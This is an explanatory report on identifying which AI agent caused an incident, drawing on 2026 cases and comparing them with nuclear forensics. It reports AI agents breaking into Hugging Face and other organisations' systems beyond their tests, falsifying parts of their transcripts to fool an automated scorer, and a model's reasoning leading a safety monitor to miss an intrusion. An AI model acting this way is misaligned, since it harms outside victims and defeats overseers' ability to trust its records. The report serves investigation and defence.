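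METR did not examine how OpenAI conducted its own investigation or check the claims in OpenAI's report. So although outsiders have confirmed much of what the agents did in that week of July, the account of when OpenAI's staff noticed and what they understood rests mainly on OpenAI's word. Hugging Face could presumably confirm the messages between the two companies, but not what happened inside OpenAI on 27 June.

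The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, and METR says it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Human investigators can check a sample of what such agents report, but that is unlikely to reveal a single decisive passage that the agents overlooked.

The most worrying finding for attribution is that the agents put considerable effort into altering their transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to see whether they had cheated. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, which would come to about 90 if that share holds for all 1,300. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, and nothing suggests that it concealed whose agents they were. But the true share could be higher than 7%, because successful falsification is hard to notice.

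The agents were trying to fool a scorer, not investigators. But investigators read the same transcripts, so they cannot treat an owner's records as a neutral account of what its agents did. They need to check those records against evidence the agents could not alter. Hugging Face, for example, matched the agents' logs against its own servers' logs. This is a reason to want victims' records even after the owner has come forward.

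METR also changed the explanation of why the agents had attacked. In July, both companies thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and that many of them already had a way to produce the answers. OpenAI's summary of the same day still lists looking up solutions online as a main reason, though it also describes agents that carried on after finding the answer because they were worried about the scoring. The two accounts of the agents' motive still did not quite agree seven weeks after the intrusion began. This did not affect the question of the operator's intent, because on either account nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face.

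### Intrusions that nobody had noticed

Hugging Face at least knew that something had broken in. On Thursday 23 July, after reading OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began searching the records of its own security tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left the connection open.

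Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved in the intrusions. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Without the search, the intrusions might never have been discovered, because no victim was looking for a culprit.

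The quick result was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. The first search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then ran a much broader search of about 481 million transcripts. Software checked them for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million, about 2%, to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

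Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that misses a quarter of such incidents, independently of one another, would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). One that misses half would find all four about 6% of the time. So the search is unlikely to be very poor, but this result doesn't show that it is good. The result probably also makes the search look better than it is, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

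Limited monitoring is one reason the incidents went undiscovered for so long. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but that for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards, by automated means. Sampling works for studying common behaviour but is badly suited to finding six runs in 141,006.

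Anthropic also revised its first published explanation of the incidents, including its account of what the model believed. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, it had decided that this explanation relied too heavily on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had restarted the model from points in the transcripts and edited the evidence it saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, behaved much the same when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. It had found the incidents in a day but needed several weeks to understand them.

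Those statements can mislead an automated reviewer too. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated, so it would have missed the incident. The same error could affect any investigation that leaves the reading to AI, as METR's largely did and as Anthropic's second search did for 9.2 million transcripts.

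Other developers and testers reported cases that summer. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so the difficulty was noticing that it had gone beyond its task, not detecting an escape. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed the same of its Gemini model. All these disclosures followed OpenAI's, which prompted at least Anthropic to look for such cases.

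Outsiders sometimes found activity by an AI system that its owner had not. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and used them to probe the site. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in August OpenAI had disclosed one aspect of that day's events, but that the probing appeared to go further than what it had disclosed. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found any link between the probing and the July intrusion. The same story cites two people familiar with a case involving the software repository RubyGems, who said that OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the activity.

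Two outside experts agreed that the May probing came from OpenAI's agents, and one said it matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". This suggests that people without access to a developer's records can sometimes recognise its agents. But these experts could compare the probing with detailed descriptions of the agents' behaviour, which OpenAI and Hugging Face had published by September. Investigators would have no such descriptions when an unfamiliar agent first appeared.

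### The espionage campaign of 2025

In Anthropic's cases and OpenAI's, finding the developer more or less established who had started the agent. In a campaign that Anthropic had reported in November 2025, the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, through accounts on the company's own service. Anthropic therefore knew which model was involved but had to infer who was behind the accounts.

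Anthropic detected the hacking operation in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the operation's extent, closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. On 13 November it reported with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group had tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

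Security researchers criticised the evidence. Anthropic's report contained none of the technical indicators, such as network addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that security companies often publish so that others can check their own records for the same intruder. The report also did not explain how the company had connected the accounts to the Chinese state. Dan Goodin reported in Ars Technica that outside experts also doubted whether the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. The company had to correct one detail that bears on this point. It first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. That is still faster than a person can type, but an ordinary script could easily do it.

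There may be good reasons to withhold such evidence, since publishing it can expose victims and reveal how a company monitors its users. But without it, readers had to trust Anthropic on the link to a state, the most consequential part of the finding, even though Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how capable its models appear. The claim that Claude was involved was much more reliable, because Anthropic was reporting on its own service and had little to gain by inventing its misuse. A developer has good evidence of what its model did, but its evidence about a customer who has taken care to hide may be no better than anyone else's.

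### Elapsed times

In the incidents below, establishing the link took about a day when someone already had a reason to look and access to the owner's records, but months when nobody was looking. A catastrophe would immediately give every developer a reason to look, so the longer intervals probably overstate how long attribution would take.

The short intervals are too optimistic a guide to a global catastrophe, because they come from limited incidents with cooperative owners. OpenAI told Hugging Face it was responsible the day after discovering its own involvement, and Anthropic searched for intrusions that no victim had reported. The networks and power supplies that investigators depend on were working normally throughout. A state that had launched an agent on purpose would have strong reasons to withhold its records, and a developer facing blame for thousands of deaths might consult its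 lawyers before contacting the victim. Even the one-day intervals measure only the time taken to find the owner or the incident. Work to explain the agents' behaviour continued for weeks afterwards.

| Case | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | First recorded action, 9 July 2026 | OpenAI links it to its own agents, 20 July | 11 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Victim announces that an AI agent did it, 16 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 4 days |
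| Hugging Face intrusion | Alert inside OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | About 1 day |
| Earlier probing of Hugging Face | Activity on 13 May 2026 | Outside researcher finds it, September | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Search begins, 23 July 2026 | Anthropic finds all three, 24 July | 1 day |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Earliest intrusion, April 2026 | Anthropic finds it, 24 July | About 3 months |
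| Anthropic's fourth incident | Intrusion in January 2026 | Anthropic finds it, August | About 7 months |
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic detects it, mid-September 2025 | Anthropic publicly names a suspected operator, 13 November | About 2 months |

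## What evidence can identify the AI system?

Hugging Face's records showed that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose model it was. OpenAI could identify the model because it held the agents' transcripts. After a catastrophe, most governments would start with less evidence than Hugging Face had, and their conclusions would depend on what else they could obtain.

### What each investigator can see

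Dehghantanha and Homayoun call a developer's access to its model and training data white-box, a deploying firm's access to its logs, instructions and reference documents grey-box, and an outsider's view of inputs, outputs and visible effects black-box. (Schneider and Breitinger used the same three labels in 2020, but their grey box was a program whose use of memory investigators could watch as it ran.)

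In a hypothetical case described by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, an AI financial adviser promotes a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer, the firm and a regulator each investigate why. The cause might be corrupted training data, a false document in the adviser's files, a hidden instruction in something it read, a model update or a weakness in the checks on its transactions.

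The developer can search the data it used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. It traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in that data, a conclusion the two researchers rate as high-confidence. The firm finds that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that its transaction checks ran as configured. This rules out some explanations and supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator builds an imitation of the adviser and shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic. But it cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what it was given to read, so its conclusion is low-confidence.

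Even the developer's conclusion deserves some caution, because its methods for connecting behaviour to particular training data are approximate and outsiders would struggle to repeat them. The developer also has a reason to prefer another explanation, since its own training went wrong in this case. The confidence ratings are the researchers' judgments about an invented incident, and nobody has yet tested their scheme on real investigations.

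Evidence also disappears at different rates. The contents of a chip's memory may not outlast a single request, and the full text that the model received usually disappears too unless someone logged it. Logs last longer, and the model and its training data last longest. But the model and training data normally stay with the developer, so victims have the least access to the evidence most likely to explain the cause. In the example, the developer also updates the model before the regulator can examine it, and the regulator cannot verify that the version it tests is the one that caused the harm. A government's most urgent request to developers may therefore be to save the exact version of the model and its logs.

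### Recognising an AI and naming the model

Investigators who have only outputs can now tell very well whether an AI wrote a piece of ordinary prose. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models one document at a time and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts written by people.

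An attack on a power grid would leave little prose, though, so behaviour matters more. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with human visitors on a test website. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement were enough to detect all seven, while bot detection from Cloudflare, a web security company, caught one. This method could help investigators if the intruder used a web browser, but it would be little help with commands sent to a pumping station, where ordinary control software also acts without human hesitation.

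Naming the model is harder. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked five detectors to name the author without a list of candidates. The best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Name the developer, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | 99.8% |
| Name the developer, for texts from the other eight developers' models | 35% |
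| Name the exact model, for all texts | 11% |

The detectors tended to attribute texts to an older model from the same developer. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. An agent that caused a new catastrophe would probably run on a recent model.

The mistakes about developers follow a pattern that could be dangerous in a crisis. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 come from the Chinese firms Moonshot and Z.ai, but the three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the two models' texts to Anthropic's Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs and the new model picks up the other's style. If investigators had equal numbers of texts from Claude, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a detector's answer of "Claude" would be right at most about 36% of the time at those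 rates.

Investigators are much more accurate when they can choose from a fixed list. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites one test in which a classifier picked the right one of five chat systems for 97.1% of texts. In another, researchers sent a model eight specially designed queries and correctly identified which of 42 versions it was over 95% of the time. The second method requires a model that will answer questions, which an agent in the middle of an attack may not do. A fixed list also fails if the responsible system is not on it, as happened with Hugging Face's first guesses.

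*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test, in which both the subject matter and the model version were new to the classifier. The classifier named the right model family 74% of the time. Attribution is also harder when the candidates are similar. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), a classifier choosing among eight models, each from a different family, was right 81% of the time, where guessing would score 12.5%. For pairs of Meta's Llama models, it was right only 61 to 72% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

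Few studies have tried to identify a model from its actions. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) used the clicks, scrolls and timing of browsing agents to identify which of 14 models each agent ran on. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, ranged from 45% for the least recognisable model to 96% for the most, compared with about 7% for guessing.

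But all the agents used the same harness, the software that turns a model's output into clicks. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, although training on both restored scores of 74 to 81%. The classifiers were also poor at detecting models they had not been trained on. For the most recognisable model, they did worse than chance at this in three of four tests. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face intrusion was an unreleased prototype, so no outsider could have trained a classifier on it.

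*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a study of programming agents, notes that evidence of a model's family does not prove which version it was or which company's service delivered it. A minister who is told "it was a Claude model" should ask which of these three facts the investigators have established.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

Many thousands of customers may use the same model, so the model's name seldom identifies the operator. The hosting company's logs are more useful. Chocron and colleagues assume that these logs cover every request for a limited period, including its input, output, time, session and account.

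An authorised body, such as a police force, can look for an AI agent in hosting companies' logs by placing a distinctive signal in something the agent is about to read. It then gives the companies the signal and a narrow time window, and they search their logs for sessions that contain it. The signal can be an exact string, such as an invented reference number, or a combination of features, such as a caller's mood and choice of topic. If the agent's own software summarises a page or transcribes speech, it can destroy an exact string, but a combination may survive.

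The researchers tested this on simulated conversations, on real web pages, and on an agent solving fifteen practice hacking challenges. They recovered every exact string they had put into a conversation or a hacking challenge. On web pages, success depended on whether the string survived the software that extracts a page's text. For combinations, they planted five features and counted a match when the detector found at least three in a conversation, or four in the other settings:

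| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low false-match rate can produce many false matches. If a hosting company had 10,000 sessions active in the time window, a 1.5% rate would match about 150 innocent sessions, and a 10.6% rate would match over 1,000. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for people to review. A stricter rule that requires all five features on web pages reduces the false-match rate to 2.0%, but finds only 86.3% of the marked sessions.

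The tests may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more data, and the false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions. Nobody has tried the method at a real hosting company or measured the time from a victim's report to a named account.

It also requires that the agent is still active, that someone can guess well what it will read next, and that the hosting company cooperates. The first two conditions may be less strict than they seem, because Chocron and colleagues allow the signal to be any sufficiently long string that the agent read and that is unique within the time window. A victim might therefore be able to use text its servers had already sent to the agent, such as an unusual error message. The stolen credentials that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face accidentally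 served much the same purpose.

Finding the account may not reveal who was using it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic had the accounts but still had to infer who was behind them.

It is unclear how long hosting companies keep these logs in practice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and sets rules for keeping the logs. It also requires firms that use such systems to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. But these duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which may not include a general-purpose programming agent. A cloud company that only rents out machines presumably knows which customer rented them, but it may have no record of what a model running there read or wrote.

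### What an agent leaves on its own machine

The operator's machine can hold much better evidence, if investigators can find it. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. OpenClaw sends its questions to an AI model, often one that another company hosts, and then acts on the answers by running commands, browsing or sending email. The researchers installed it on a test machine, performed one action at a time and compared copies of the disk from before and after. They recovered:

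- settings that named the model and its version and listed the agent's permissions, with older copies
- transcripts of users' messages, the agent's commands and their results, and whatever reasoning the model's provider had disclosed
- notes the agent had kept about its user and its earlier work
- scheduled tasks, with a record of each run
- records of helper agents that the main agent had started

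Such a disk can establish which model an agent used and is probably the best available evidence of what the operator asked for. Investigators should still compare the transcripts with other records, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some of theirs. OpenClaw keeps separate running logs that could reveal a command missing from a transcript, but it deletes logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up, so anyone who restarts the agent to see what it does may lose them.

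Gruber and Hilgert judge how far a person was responsible for an agent's action by tracing it back through the agent's reasoning to whatever prompted it. They place each action on a scale from directly instructed by the user, through derived by the agent from an ambiguous instruction, to initiated by the agent. They label an action "indeterminate" when the evidence is insufficient to place it.

An investigator could mistake an AI agent's decision for a person's, or the reverse. When the main agent gives a helper agent a task, the helper's transcript labels the instruction as coming from a "user", so someone who read only that file might blame a person for the main agent's decision. An action with no recent message before it may come from a task that a person scheduled weeks earlier. Even if the agent did initiate an action, it may still have been under control, because the operator may have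 wanted it to take initiative and been able to stop it at any time.

Investigators can check the reconstruction by giving the agent the same inputs again, but it may behave differently. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a list of things to check regularly. They say this happens because the model's output is partly random, the notes and files it reads change over time, and outside services return different answers.

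One replay that fails to reproduce the harmful action does not rule out an agent. If the agent takes that action in 10% of runs, five replays will all miss it about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and twenty will all miss it about 12% of the time. A replay that does reproduce the action shows only that the agent could have taken it, not that it did.

The agent's stated reasoning is also incomplete evidence. Anthropic and Google release only summaries of their leading models' reasoning, and earlier research cited by Gruber and Hilgert found that a model's stated reasoning often omits what influenced its answer. The summaries from one Google model were still informative in Gruber and Hilgert's own tests. They tested one version of one program on one operating system, so other agents may leave fewer traces.

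### The person behind the agent, and the agent itself

So far, asking which AI agent acted has mostly meant asking whose agent it was, but lawyers have begun to separate the two questions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin" identity for the link between an AI's action and a responsible human, and "thick" identity for the agent itself, meaning a lasting unit with its own coherent goals.

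In a hypothetical case set in 2030, a householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and some AI in the chain connects the house to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, several of the agents no longer exist. Thin identity would establish whether the householder, a software company or someone else was in charge of the agent responsible, and thick identity would establish whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or eighteen.

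Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why the second task is hard. Agents work in swarms, and a swarm may combine models from several developers. An agent can gradually change its model, instructions and memory until little of the original remains. An agent may exist for only a few minutes. It can produce copies with an equal claim to be the original. Nobody can read a model's goals directly, so investigators have to infer them from behaviour.

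Governments mainly need thin identity to assign blame, because the law holds people, companies and states responsible. Thick identity matters more for containment. If seventeen copies of a system share a goal, closing the account that runs one of them may do little to contain the rest. Arbel and colleagues propose requiring AI agents to act through registered companies with identifiable human owners. That could speed up the search for an owner, but only for agents whose operators had complied before the incident.

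### Models that anyone can run

Much of this evidence becomes weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run it. An operator can then run the model on its own machines, so no hosting company has a log to search or an account to close. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents run this way from their method, but they include open models used through hosting services such as OpenRouter, since those requests still come from an account and can leave records.

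The name of the model is also much weaker evidence of who was responsible. When Hugging Face investigated its intruder, it ran a Chinese company's open model on its own machines. Any traces of that model there would have come from the victim's investigation, and anyone who concluded from them that China was behind the attack would have been wrong.

Public weights do help investigators get an identical copy of a suspect model. Schneider and Breitinger warned that such a copy is hard to obtain, because training involves random choices that nobody can exactly repeat. But investigators can download a published model and examine it as closely as its developer could, except for the training data.

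This method works only if the operator has not trained the model further. Modarres and colleagues could distinguish Llama and Qwen models from versions that they had lightly retrained on mathematics problems. They could also distinguish smaller models from the larger models used to train them, with 75%, 78% and over 99% accuracy for three pairs. But their classifiers had samples from both models in each pair. Investigators would have no samples from a version that existed only on the operator's machines, so they might identify only its family. To find the operator, they would need older kinds of evidence, such as records of who owned, rented or paid for the machines.

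### Which evidence has worked within hours

Investigators do not have to collect these kinds of evidence in order. Chocron and colleagues propose sending the same request to every participating hosting company at once, so the search for an operator could begin before anyone had identified the model.

Real incidents provide only limited evidence that investigators could identify the AI system within hours. Hugging Face analysed its records quickly, but the analysis did not show whose agent was involved. OpenAI traced an alert to its own test the same day, but that alert concerned activity on its own network. The studies of writing style, browsing behaviour, planted signals and OpenClaw all took place under test conditions.

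| Evidence | Question it can help answer | Has it worked within hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | AI or not; sometimes the developer | One query per text in tests; not shown in a live incident |
| Clicks and timing | AI or not; which model, if already known | Not shown in a live incident |
| Victim's server records | AI or not | Yes, at Hugging Face |
| Hosting company's logs, searched for a planted signal | Which operator's account | Not shown; no time measured |
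| Operator's machine | Which model; what the operator asked for | Not shown; investigators must first find the machine |
| Developer's own records | Which model; whose agent, if it was the developer's | Yes, for activity inside OpenAI's own network |
| Developer's examination of the model and its training | Why the model behaved as it did | No; Anthropic needed weeks to explain its incidents |

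## How fast can a nuclear explosion be traced?

Investigators of AI incidents have had very little practice at working to a deadline of hours. Nuclear scientists have prepared for decades for a similar problem, an unclaimed nuclear explosion in a city. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) repeats a list of questions that a president would ask within minutes, including who did it, whether they had help and whether there are more bombs. Ministers facing the blackout would ask similar questions.

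Nobody has had to answer those questions after a real attack. The published times are estimates based on old weapons tests, exercises and seizures of smuggled material.

### From explosion to source

Nuclear forensics is the analysis of nuclear material, or of the debris from an explosion, to find out where the material came from and how it was made. A working group of physicists and chemists described the process in the American Physical Society and AAAS's *Nuclear Forensics*, published in 2008. (AAAS is the American Association for the Advancement of Science.)

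Investigators first establish that the explosion was nuclear from the size of the blast, the seismic waves and the radiation. They then need debris, but the crater is too radioactive to enter for some time, so teams collect fallout downwind while aircraft sample the drifting cloud. Less than a millionth of a gram of the explosion's products can be enough to analyze. But the teams need several samples, because some elements condense sooner than others and no single sample is representative.

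Laboratories then measure the isotopes in the debris, which are forms of an element that differ in mass. Their proportions indicate whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium, how the material was produced and when someone last processed it chemically. Scientists use computer models to infer the probable type of device from these measurements. Analysts also compare the results with records and samples of known materials, and this may suggest some sources and exclude others. In the United States, a separate group combines these findings with intelligence and police evidence before national leaders decide whom to blame.

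Three members of the field had published their own timetable two years earlier. May, Davis and Jeanloz (2006), in *Preparing for the Worst*, gave estimates that mostly agree with the working group's:

| Step | May, Davis and Jeanloz | American Physical Society and AAAS |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the explosion was nuclear | Less than an hour | An hour or less |
| Identify the fuel as uranium or plutonium | Hours to weeks | Hours to days |
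| Establish the material's age and history | 1 to 2 weeks for a full chemical and physical description | A week to months |
| Reconstruct the device's design | No separate estimate | Weeks to months |
| Name a source | Hours to years | No single estimate; leaders face days to months of uncertainty |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because May chaired the 2008 group and Davis was a member.

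Identifying the bomb's fuel within a day or two would exclude many countries, but it could not narrow the list to one. In 2008, seven countries were known to have exploded a plutonium bomb, and another six had enough plutonium from reactors to make one. More than 40 had enough highly enriched uranium for at least one weapon.

Some of the delay occurs because certain measurements have to wait for isotopes to decay, but much of it comes from shortages of staff and equipment. The working group counted about 35 to 50 scientists in nuclear forensics at the American national laboratories and thought an emergency would require two to three times as many. It also expected the lack of tested field equipment to add days of delay.

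Later reviews were less specific about time. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) reported that exercises produced the first results almost immediately, but that the whole analysis took "longer than is desired". Those exercises were easier than a real attack would be, because the laboratories had advance notice and fairly good data. In 2021 the National Academies found that the analysis had become faster, partly because laboratories had learned to do some tasks at the same time, but they did not say by how much.

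Officials repeatedly told the 2021 committee that in an emergency "the walls would come down" between agencies holding secret data. The committee thought it was a mistake to rely on this unless the agencies had already set up and practised ways of sharing the data. The warnings that OpenAI missed suggest that AI companies would need the same practice.

### The test-ban monitoring network

States have organised detection better than any other part of tracing a nuclear explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network and sends the results to member states. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, while other stations pick up sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles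 or gases. EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* reports that the seismic stations can detect an event within seconds to tens of minutes.

Computers then work out which signals came from the same event and issue three lists, which come out one, four and six hours after the event according to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. The first list uses the main seismic and underwater stations. The second adds low-pitched sound and data that the computers request from further seismic stations, and the third adds data that arrived late. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* stresses that nobody intervenes up to this point. Analysts then review the results within two days, though another CTBTO description gives later times for every stage: two, six and twelve hours for the lists and four to six days for the reviewed bulletin. On either timetable, governments that distrust each other receive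 the same facts on the first day without having to negotiate for them.

The lists establish that something happened, and roughly where and when, but seldom what it was. The analysts' bulletins have included about 760,000 events in 25 years, by Qorbani's count, or some 83 a day. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham give the results of the automatic screening that tries to set aside events that were clearly not nuclear:

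| Result of screening | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Set aside as natural or otherwise non-nuclear | 32% |
| Too small to consider | 35% |
| Not enough data | 19% |
| Considered but not set aside | 14% |

At those rates, about a dozen events a day remain after screening, nearly all of them presumably earthquakes. The organisation leaves it to governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

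Radioactive gas can show whether an explosion was nuclear, but detecting it is slow. An underground nuclear explosion produces radioactive xenon, which can seep out through rock because it reacts with almost nothing. The wind then has to carry the xenon to a monitoring station, which collects air for many hours before it can measure a sample. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts must trace the air's path backwards to rule them out.

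North Korea's tests show how much the delay varies. The network's seismic stations recorded the test of 9 October 2006 immediately. The United States collected air samples two days later and on 16 October confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. About two weeks after the test, the network detected xenon from it in northern Canada. When North Korea tested again on 12 February 2013, member states had the first data in little more than an hour, but the network did not detect xenon until 55 days later, at a station in Japan. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, so less than a thousandth of the original amount was left. Analysts could still match the remaining gas to the date of the test, but it was detected too late to show whether the bomb had used uranium or plutonium.

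Nobody needed the gas to know that North Korea was responsible in either case, because the explosions were inside the country and its government announced them. If a bomb hidden in a foreign city exploded, there would be no such announcement, and the location would not show who was responsible.

The Vela event shows what can happen without those clues. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite built to detect nuclear explosions recorded a double flash over the remote ocean south of Africa. Such a flash is the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. No state claimed it, and aircraft sent to look for debris found none. A panel of scientists convened by the White House concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion and might have come from a tiny meteoroid hitting the satellite. Several American intelligence bodies disagreed, and many researchers suspect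 an Israeli test, perhaps with South African help. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that it was a nuclear explosion, citing underwater sound and radioactive iodine found in Australian sheep. After 47 years, governments have still not agreed publicly even on whether the event was nuclear, though that question would be settled within an hour if a city were attacked.

### A databank of nuclear materials

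The slowest step in the timetable is naming a source, and May, Davis and Jeanloz blamed this mainly on missing data. Investigators can measure debris very precisely and still have nothing to compare it with. In 2006 the three proposed an international databank with these parts:

- a database of the chemical and physical properties of known plutonium and highly enriched uranium
- a library of small samples of those materials, or guaranteed access to them
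- agreed procedures for analysing samples and handling the data

Laboratories in several countries would do the analyses under a body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so that no single government could bias the results. Contributing states would gain a say in decisions about attribution and the response.

It might also gain protection from a false accusation. May, Davis and Jeanloz argue that excluding a source is usually easier than identifying one, and can be just as important while leaders are deciding what to do. If the debris differs from everything a state has ever produced, that state is probably innocent, even if the actual source is still unknown.

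As a hypothetical example, suppose ten states are equally likely sources, at 10% each, and six of them have contributed samples, none of which matches the debris. If the samples are complete, those six are cleared and the probability for each of the other four rises to 25%. If a guilty contributor has a 10% chance of escaping a match, perhaps because its samples did not cover all its stocks, the probability falls to about 2% for each of the six and rises to about 22% for each of the other four.

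The databank therefore protects participating states partly by shifting suspicion onto states outside it. An innocent state that kept its samples secret would become more than twice as suspect, even with no new evidence about its own material. May, Davis and Jeanloz count on this pressure to encourage cooperation. The same pressure could be dangerous if the state under suspicion had nuclear weapons and lawful reasons for secrecy.

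States do have such reasons, because the composition of weapons material is usually a military secret and companies that make reactor fuel guard their methods from competitors. The IAEA holds some data on civilian material under confidentiality agreements with its members. The American Physical Society and AAAS thought these agreements might delay an investigation even if they did not block it. States may also have less respectable motives, such as avoiding blame for stolen material, and the secrecy laws that protect a legitimate programme make those motives hard to detect.

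May, Davis and Jeanloz suggested protecting secrets by hashing each record, which turns it into a short code that investigators could compare without seeing the record itself. But an ordinary hash changes completely if the record changes slightly, and two laboratories never measure the same piece of uranium identically. The databank would have to sort measurements into agreed ranges before hashing them, and measurements near the edge of a range might still fail to match.

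The National Research Council also warned that the data would be skewed towards what willing states chose to share, that some of it would be wrong, deliberately or not, and that conflicts with American records could make it harder to convince other countries of an American finding. By 2010, the United States was encouraging countries to build their own databases without necessarily linking them. This approach gets sensitive data collected but defeats much of the proposal's purpose, because a rival would again have to trust a government's account of its own database.

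### Would investigators find the culprit anyway?

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2013) think this debate pays too much attention to debris from the explosion. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they conclude that a state could not secretly give terrorists a bomb and escape retaliation, because investigators would very probably identify the terrorists and then their sponsor.

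With no nuclear attacks to study, they used a decade of ordinary terrorism from the Global Terrorism Database. The more people an attack killed, the more often someone identified the group behind it:

| Attacks | Share attributed to a group |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths | 40% |
| 100 deaths or more | 73% |
| 10 deaths or more, in the United States or a major ally | 97% |

Tracing an attack from a terrorist group to its state sponsor relies on there being few suspects. Few states sponsor terrorists, most sponsored groups have only one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A state would also want to give a bomb to a group it knew well, which would make the connection easier to find. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center policy brief, credits past attributions to phone intercepts, informants, routine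 police work and tips from allies. Physical forensics would help, but the brief argues that the case would not depend on it.

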